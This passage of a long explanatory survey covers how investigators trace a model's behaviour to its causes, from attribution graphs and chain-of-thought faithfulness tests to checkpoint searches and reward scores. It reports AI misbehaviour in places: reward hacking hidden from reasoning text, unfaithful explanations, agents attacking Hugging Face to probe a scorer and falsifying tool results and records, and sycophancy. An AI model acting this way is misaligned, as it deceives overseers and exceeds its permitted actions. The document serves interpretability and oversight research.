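Removing part of the input shows whether it mattered, but not how the model used it. Activation patching investigates this by copying numbers from one run of the model into another. The investigator chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of thin cloud and one of the same scene under a clear sky. They run the model on the first input and save the numbers it computes at one place in the network. They then run it on the second input, insert the saved numbers at the same place, and let the run continue. If the model now gives its answer from the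 first run, the inserted numbers carried the information that determined which of the two answers it gave.

Lindsey and colleagues did a closely related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and answered "Sacramento" when the prompt named Oakland instead. The researchers identified the internal units that represented Texas in the first run and California in the second. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The model must therefore have relied at least partly on the state as an intermediate step. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes required stronger activation.

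The method requires a good pair of inputs and an idea of where to look. A language model has many layers and a prompt has many positions, and testing each combination takes another run. The result also applies only to the difference between the two inputs. Swapping Dallas for Oakland doesn't show how the model recognised that the question was about a capital, because both prompts ask for one.

### Attribution graphs

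Anthropic's attribution graphs are an attempt to map the whole chain from input to output without first guessing what is in it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build them. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the layers of the model that process each position separately. The transcoder's units, called features, number up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, far more than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

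The imitation is far from perfect. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the imitation and the model. They also copy the attention weights from the original run and keep them fixed. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, and the links between features become simple multiplications:

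contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = activity of *s* × strength of the connection from *s* to *t*

The contributions to a feature in the graph add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group related features by hand. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

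The graph describes the imitation, so conclusions drawn from it about the real model are only hypotheses. To test them, the researchers suppress features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, as expected from the graph, and the model named other state capitals. For the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The match gets worse with distance because differences between the imitation and the real model accumulate from layer to layer.

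Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that when a graph works, a trained user can usually see the overall picture within one to two hours. But failures seem likely to be common in debugging, where inputs are often unusual. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

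The graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes an error happens because a feature stayed inactive. When Haiku gets a question, its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little about the person, this suppression can lead to an invented answer. To find such features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an unknown name such as the made-up "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

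### Why the model attended there

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one word and not another, which is an important part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but not to whatever made the model attend to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that made B correct. The researchers report that this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

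Four months later, Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap. An attention score comes from multiplying two vectors, one from each position, and both are approximately sums of features. The score therefore splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*f*ᵢᵀ *W* *g*ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of feature *f*ᵢ at the current position, *b*ⱼ is the activity of feature *g*ⱼ at the other position, and *W* is a matrix of the head's parameters. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend to the other position.

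For "Aunt Sally", one of the important features represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed it from the attention calculation at "Sally", the model suggested generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the model attended to option B because of "correct answer" features there, and moving those features to another option shifted the model's choice.

A third example is closer to debugging. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found no clear evidence that it recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No".

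The method explains the score but not the competition between positions, in which a token can receive attention because the others scored poorly. It also leaves unexplained where the features behind the score came from. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes largely hid how the "correct answer" features arose.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that process images, where building one for a simple question about a picture takes 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the graphs to image generators, but also holds attention fixed.

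Much of the recent progress is in automation. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the model's neurons and uses software to group and describe them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping. On prompts about state capitals like the Dallas one, it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, and a second model flagged those worth a person's attention. This saves a great deal of labour, but the graphs were already known to work on state capitals, and better labels do not add information that a graph leaves out.

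### Testing the tools on planted errors

An explanation method is useful for debugging only if it reveals a fault that the investigator doesn't already know about. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and co-workers proposed that, at a minimum, a saliency map should change when the network changes. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Those maps mostly showed edges in the picture, which look convincing whatever the network has learned.

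Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users detect a model's reliance on spurious cues. A spurious cue is something that happens to go with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. They planted such cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions such as saliency maps, scores for human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also indicated a spurious cue in models that did not use one.

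*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some of these methods may be effective. It, too, compares explanations from models that learned a spurious cue with explanations from models that did not. An investigator rarely has a model without the cue to compare against, but an older checkpoint of a self-training system may be a near substitute. A shift between two checkpoints' saliency maps for the same photographs, such as from the clouds to the edge of the lens, is easier to notice than an odd patch in a single map.

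Attribution graphs haven't clearly overcome this problem. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit, so they treat a search that finds nothing as only slight evidence that a model is harmless.

### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

Better engineering may improve some of these results, but there are also mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, which many people regard as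 a reason to trust them.

An invented example shows the problem. Two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 10. As the input goes from 0 to 10, Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while Model B's output rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 5 | Output at 10 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly higher input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
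| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

A complete method has to give models A and B the same attribution, because both outputs end 1 above the baseline. An investigator who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output. Model C gets an attribution of 0 although its output depends on the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that mistakenly took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

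The theorem covers any rule that uses such attributions alone to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour near an input. A rule's sensitivity is the worst-case probability that it detects the behaviour in models that have it, and its specificity is the worst-case probability that it rejects the behaviour in models that don't. For every such rule, the two add up to at most 1, which is the same total as tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

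The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the real input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, as a black image does for most photographs. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, as in the table, and neural networks of ordinary size are. The researchers also found failures on average, which may matter more in practice than the theorem's worst case, both in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

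The theorem does not apply to linear models, because changing an input by a given amount always has the same effect on their output. It also does not apply to questions about infinitely small changes, which the plain gradient answers correctly. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then querying the model many times. To find out whether the sky classifier relies on the smear, an investigator can add it to 200 clean photographs, erase it from 200 smeared ones, and count how many labels change. This takes 800 runs of the finished model but no new training.

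Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from the observation that two models can fit the same data equally well but rank correlated features differently. If thin cloud nearly always comes with a pale horizon, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on the cloud's texture and another a classifier that relies on the horizon. Using the same ranking for both classifiers must be wrong for one of them, unless the ranking leaves the two features tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to the whole group. Attribution to a group is often precise enough for tracing an error, since the investigator can examine all the training photographs that have both thin cloud and a pale horizon.

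### From the cue to its origin

This step can identify the cue that the model uses now, but not why training made it a cue. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that developers had trained to satisfy the known biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers. One bias was to score recipes higher when they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the support came from ordinary recipe features. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

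The researchers knew where the chocolate came from because the training data was designed to teach it. But they were surprised to find the bias features active in every conversation with a user, even on unrelated topics. They think fine-tuning most likely linked the biases to the model's role as an assistant because that was the simplest solution available. The graph alone cannot confirm this, because it shows only the model after training. Checking it would require earlier checkpoints, to see when the link appeared, and the examples and rewards the model was training on at the time.

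## Asking the model why it did it

A language model can also generate an explanation of its output, which takes an investigator far less effort to get than an attribution graph. Many current models generate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An investigator can also ask for an explanation afterward.

Each token a model writes becomes input for the next one, so a wrong step in its reasoning text can lead to a wrong answer. The text is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the answer, and unfaithful if it leaves out something that mattered or justifies an answer the model would have given anyway for other reasons.

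A requested explanation comes after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. It is faithful only if whatever produced the answer also shapes the explanation. Otherwise the model is making up a plausible explanation from its own transcript, as an outsider could. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

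The request for an explanation also has to go to the checkpoint that gave the answer, because a newer checkpoint can only comment on text that different parameters produced.

### Planting a cue

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the remark. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits Miles Turpin and co-workers with showing in 2023 that models can write reasoning that justifies an answer they chose because of a superficial cue.

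In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models trained to reason at length. On average across several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with an exploitable flaw in the reward signal. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

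*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) separates two rates that such tests often mix:

unmentioned influence = *f* × (1 − *m*)

*f* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *m* is the share of those answers in which the model acknowledges the cue in its reasoning text. When the user stated the cue explicitly, *m* for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.15 to 0.60 to 0.82 as the researchers raised the reasoning effort, while *f* hardly changed. If *f* were 0.3, the share of all answers that follow the cue without acknowledging it would fall from about 26% to about 5%, although the cue would influence the model just as often. For several other models, more effort made little difference to *m*. An investigator should therefore record the effort setting, and should not treat a missing acknowledgement at low effort as strong evidence that the cue had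 no influence.

A planted cue tests only the influences that researchers thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions without hints and looks for contradictions, such as a model that argues for the same answer to two logically opposed questions. Models that think before answering were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers edited the reasoning text of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably did not depend on that step.

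All these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the network works inside, as critics point out. This limitation matters less for debugging, where the first step is to find out what would make the failure go away. Activation patching can independently check the network's internals.

### *Did the Model Use That?*

A single change of answer may also be sampling noise. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having the model answer once with a piece of information and four times without it. The paper calls the four answers given without it counterfactual answers.

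| Counterfactual answers that match the suggestion | Model gave the suggested answer | Model gave another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential | Not influential |
| 2 of 4 | Not scored | Not influential |
| 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential | Not influential |

This definition leaves out information that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway. It also leaves out a suggestion that changes the model's answer, but not to the suggested one.

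The model has to end each response with a line that names the information it relied on or says "none". Balanced accuracy averages how often the line names information that influenced the response and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it, or guesses at random.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions that included user suggestions. The table shows some of their results, along with results for a small open model before and after they trained it.

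| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Because the providers hide the models' reasoning, these rates cover only the text that users see and are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. The rates also depend on where the information comes from. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer.

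The training method, CREDIT, starts from the model's own responses. A program uses the counterfactual answers to label each piece of information, then rewrites only the final line of the response to match the label. If a suggestion was influential, the program names it in the new line and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the edited responses raised its balanced accuracy on 105 test questions from 0.49 to 0.86. Spelling out the criterion in the prompt achieved only 0.51. When the model was instead trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final line stayed at 0.50.

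Another experiment used reinforcement learning alone. Each rollout received a reward of 1 if its final line was right about the influence and 0 if it was wrong. Throughout the run, the model named the suggestion in only 2–5% of influenced rollouts. One reason is that about 79% of rollouts were not influenced, so a model that always wrote "none" already got most of the reward. Another is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. If rollouts are independent, a group of eight influenced ones has only a 15% chance of containing at least one acknowledgement when the rate is 2%, and a 34% chance when it is 5%.

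The model could also earn the reward more easily by ignoring the suggestion, which made "none" the correct line. Its answers became more accurate during training, which fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the reinforcement learning method they adapted, because their version left out parts of it, including a balance between influenced and uninfluenced examples.

The skill that CREDIT taught transferred only partly. CREDIT trained the model on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy also rose for two sources that were not in the training data, from 0.51 to 0.75 for a tag in the question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user who claimed expertise. Rewording these two sources shrank the gains to 0.04 and 0.08. Performance on notes in the system prompt hardly improved. In one test the model almost always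 followed such a note, even when the note was wrong, but named it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either the user or nothing.

The trained model still made mistakes in about one in six responses. In 48 of the 50 false acknowledgements that the researchers examined, the model credited information it had not needed. In 32 of 50 omissions, it presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

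Removing the information and running the model again is more reliable than asking the model. Even one extra answer reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this estimate is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to set the label. Asking becomes more useful when a prompt contains many pieces of information, since each needs its own reruns, or when removing a piece would change the task, such as a tool output in the middle of an agent's work.

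### Can a model report its internal states?

A model can learn to write accurate lines of this kind without observing anything inside itself. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier which saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. They therefore claim only that the model reports accurately, not that it introspects.

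To test introspection, researchers need an internal state that they already know. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses concept injection, in which researchers take the pattern of activity that represents a concept, add it to the network while it runs, and ask the model about its internal state. Models could answer accurately in some circumstances. According to the paper, however, apparent introspection is often an illusion, and injection puts models in a situation they never encounter in training or normal use.

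An injected concept can also leak into the text, and the model could then infer the concept from its own words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out by keeping the first turn of the conversation fixed, injecting the concept only there, and switching the injection off before the question. The transcript is therefore the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses still contained information about whether a concept had been injected, and which one. The paper suggests that the injected pattern persists in the network and later processing uses it to answer the question, which does not require a dedicated ability to monitor oneself.

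*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate, would change if the state changed, does not rely on text the model has already written, and comes from an internal representation of the state instead of a direct translation of the state into words. The last condition is the hardest to establish. The study says its results support a "functional metacognitive interpretation", in which the network processes information about its state before it answers.

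These experiments make it fairly likely that a model's reports can sometimes depend on its internal states. But the experiments concern concepts that are active during the run, whereas a learned assumption is stored in the parameters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which models identified tendencies they had learned. However, a model that can report its tendency to recommend chocolate may have no access to the training examples that produced this tendency. If it names any examples, the investigator should treat its answer as a guess and check the training data.

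### Inferring a motive from logged reasoning

Agents write far more reasoning text than a model that answers a single question, and investigators have used this text to infer agents' motives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI at first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

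The investigators had an AI model tag every motive that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the program that scored the test in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scoring program for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Many agents were also already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the scoring program worked.

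The cautious wording is justified. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and METR considers some motives hard to tell apart. The tagging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. Agents also falsified some tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests. Above all, the investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, so they could not, for example, rerun it with the scoring rules stated openly to see whether fewer agents joined.

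The reasoning text may be more trustworthy here than the records of actions. The agents tried to alter those records to fool the scorer, but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. METR suggests the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, though it says there could be other explanations.

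Reading the reasoning is still better than inferring a motive from the action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. When Anthropic used simulated environments to replay incidents involving its own models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true in the replay, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

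### When explanations become training data

Training can change a model's explanations, like its other outputs, without making them more faithful. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model often drafted its final line in the reasoning text. The finished line contradicted the draft in 2% of those cases before training and 26% afterwards. In one example, the model was asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a tag in the question gave the wrong answer, Fidel Castro. The model named the tag as the source in its reasoning but wrote "none" in the final line.

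The researchers also trained a copy of the model on final lines taken at random from other examples. This copy named the suggestion in 22% of cases, whether or not the suggestion had been influential. It had learned what such a statement sounds like, but its statements contained no information about influence.

Self-training can produce similar data without anyone shuffling it. In another of their tests, untrained Qwen3-8B received trivia questions with a correct suggestion attached. On questions where the model's own knowledge was clear, it gave 427 correct answers, 93 of which depended on the suggestion. The untrained model acknowledges the suggestion's influence in only about 3% of such cases. A developer who keeps every response with a correct answer, as in STaR, would keep all 93. More than a fifth of the new training data would then depend on the suggestion, nearly always without acknowledging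 it.

In the original version of STaR, when the model failed a problem, the developers gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning. This can teach useful steps, but it probably also teaches the next model to present an answer it was given as one it worked out. After several rounds, the explanations may sound more alike and more convincing, and investigators may be unable to tell from the text whether they have become more accurate.

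The written reasoning is still worth keeping as evidence. METR's June progress report (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on it for hard tasks. Their architecture does not allow long chains of step-by-step reasoning without it. Much of the work on a hard problem therefore has to be written out, even if the reasoning written for an easy question mostly doesn't affect the answer. The companies also told METR that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible. Zhou and colleagues, citing Young, add that models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

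Reasoning text is more informative when it names a cue, because the investigator can remove that cue and test its effect within a few replays. Failure to mention a cue is only weak evidence that the cue had no effect. To keep the text useful as evidence, developers should avoid rewarding it for how it reads. They can also repeat the cue test on every saved checkpoint. If later checkpoints follow the cue as often as earlier ones but mention it less, training has made the explanations less faithful without changing the behaviour.

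## Finding when the behaviour arose and what rewarded it

A model's own explanation is unreliable evidence of when it learned something, so the investigator uses the developer's records. The investigator first compares groups of users and products, then releases, then the checkpoints between two releases, and finally the scores that each reward signal gave to outputs with and without the behaviour. The early comparisons need only stored outputs and reduce the number of checkpoints and rewards to examine.

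### Comparing groups and releases

If a failure comes mostly from one group of users, one kind of prompt or one product, the cause is probably something specific to that group. Suppose a group produces a share *r* of all outputs and a share *m* of all failures. Its failure rate, divided by everyone else's, is

ratio = (*m*/*r*) / ((1 − *m*)/(1 − *r*))

If one customer's cameras supply 10% of the sky photographs but half of the thin clouds labelled clear, the classifier makes this error nine times as often on those photographs as on the rest. Those cameras may point at skies with more thin cloud, so the investigator also compares their photographs with similar ones from other cameras.

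*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for looking for misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance. The tool picks out actions that are more common in one group of AI agents than in others, and a person then decides which are harmful. Many will reflect legitimate differences in strategy.

The product matters because the same model can behave differently in different software. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation in their repository. Some agents always silently followed the instructions and others never did, and the same model's behaviour could change with the program that ran it. The tests use fixed public prompts and cost a few dollars or less per model, so a developer can repeat them on every release.

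Some behaviours appear suddenly with a release, like the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days in 2025. But a model's name does not always identify a release, because providers can update a model without renaming it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Investigators should therefore record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

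Investigators also need to know how much a single version's answers vary. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases, the same version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, none of the earlier studies it reviews reported the smallest change they could have detected.

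When investigators don't know which behaviour to look for, software can suggest candidates. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a pipeline that compares two models' outputs, describes possible differences in plain language and tests each one statistically. The pipeline can find only differences that its prompts bring out.

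### Searching the checkpoints

Suppose a developer saved 64 checkpoints between two releases, and only the later release shows the behaviour. The investigator tests checkpoint 32. If the behaviour appears, it began at that checkpoint or earlier. Otherwise, it began later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests narrow 64 checkpoints to one.

Each comparison needs many samples if the behaviour is rare. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, the investigator needs about this many outputs from each of the two checkpoints:

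*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 outputs per checkpoint. Distinguishing 5% from 30% takes about 30, and 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

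Measuring the starting model and six checkpoints at 2,300 outputs each takes about 16,000 outputs, compared with about 150,000 for measuring every checkpoint. But after one wrong verdict, the search continues in the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints. If three of the six checkpoints have the behaviour and three don't, the chance that all six verdicts are right is about 0.8³ × 0.975³, or 47%. (The false-alarm rate is 5%, but only half of false alarms look like a rise.) With about 6,400 outputs per checkpoint, the chances of missing a real rise and of finding a false one each fall to 1%, and the search succeeds about 94% of the time.

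When a behaviour consists of a single word, the investigator can measure it with less noise by recording the probability that each checkpoint gives to that word at fixed places in fixed texts, which requires no sampling.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a search of this kind on Pythia, a family of small language models with 154 public checkpoints per training run. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. Knowing when a behaviour arose can therefore also help investigators find its mechanism, because it gives them two nearly identical models to compare.

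Chance may partly determine when a behaviour appears during training. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten random seeds for each model size and found that the same skill appeared at different times, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. A jump at checkpoint 40 is therefore not enough to show that the batches just before it contained something unusual.

The search works only if the behaviour, once present, stays. Baherwani and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly and checked that it held for their tasks. Suppose that a behaviour is present from checkpoint 10 to 20, disappears, and returns at checkpoint 50. The search tests checkpoint 32, finds nothing, and continues in the later half, where it finds the behaviour at checkpoint 50. The investigator misses the first episode, although rollouts from that episode may have entered the training data and caused the second.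 Measuring every eighth checkpoint beforehand would have revealed the first episode at checkpoint 16.

A model can come to prefer a wrong answer during training and later reverse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows two models trained on ordinary web text that had to choose between two names. It measures their preference as the correct name's score minus the wrong name's score. For the first model, this difference fell to −0.260 at step 25,000 but ended at +0.141, so comparing only the untrained and finished models would have missed its earlier preference for the wrong name. For the second, it fell to −0.259 at step 40,000 and was still −0.231 at the end.

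The search is also unreliable when the rate rises gradually. If the rate climbs evenly from 1% to 2% over the 64 checkpoints, it is 1.5% at checkpoint 32. A test with 2,300 outputs per checkpoint detects the difference between 1% and 1.5% only about a third of the time, so a second search could easily give a different date. Distinguishing two neighbouring checkpoints would take more than nine million outputs from each. It is better to measure a few evenly spaced checkpoints and plot the rate. A steady slope suggests a reward or data source that was present throughout, and a change in the slope can be matched with a change in the training.

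Even if investigators accurately date when a behaviour appeared, it may have begun earlier. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a behaviour seen after reinforcement learning may have been absent or rare before, or already present in the original training data.

### Comparing reward scores

Once the dates are known, the investigator examines the reward signals that were active at the time. For each signal, they collect several outputs for the same prompt and compare the average scores:

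uplift = average score with the behaviour − average score without it

The prompts have to match when comparing rewards, because a behaviour may be more common in the kinds of responses that score higher for unrelated reasons. Goblins, for example, are more common in stories than in tax advice, and a reward may favour stories whether or not they mention goblins.

A slight preference can matter a lot over many rounds. Suppose the model writes two answers to each prompt, and the developer trains it on the one with the higher score. When exactly one of the two contains a certain phrase, the reward prefers that answer with probability *w*. If *p* is the share of answers with the phrase, the share among the selected answers is

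*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

While the phrase is rare, this is close to 2*wp*. If the model reproduces the mix it trained on, each round multiplies the phrase's frequency by about 2*w*, which corresponds to the factor *g* for the mislabelled clouds. With *w* = 0.5, the frequency stays constant. With *w* = 0.6, it grows by about 20% a round and is about six times as high after ten rounds, even though the phrase lost 40% of the direct comparisons.

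Uplift shows only that the behaviour and higher scores are correlated. Answers with the phrase may also be longer or livelier, and those qualities may explain the scores instead. A stricter test is to replace the phrase in a single answer with a neutral one and score both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to filter proposed explanations of a reward model's scores. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that the reward model might favour regardless of quality, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from such findings made them more resistant to superficial cues.

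Biases of this kind are common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found biases towards the styles of particular models. These seem especially risky in self-training, because a reward could keep selecting the same model's habits from one round to the next. The human preferences used to train reward models can contain similar patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark and recovered biases involving length, formatting and the wording of refusals without looking for them specifically.

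An investigator who tests many reward signals should expect some false leads. With 20 harmless signals and a significance level of 5%, on average one will appear to favour the behaviour.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed public account of tracing a behaviour to its origin in training. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. No test score had dropped and no training statistic had jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change.

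OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though it says the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

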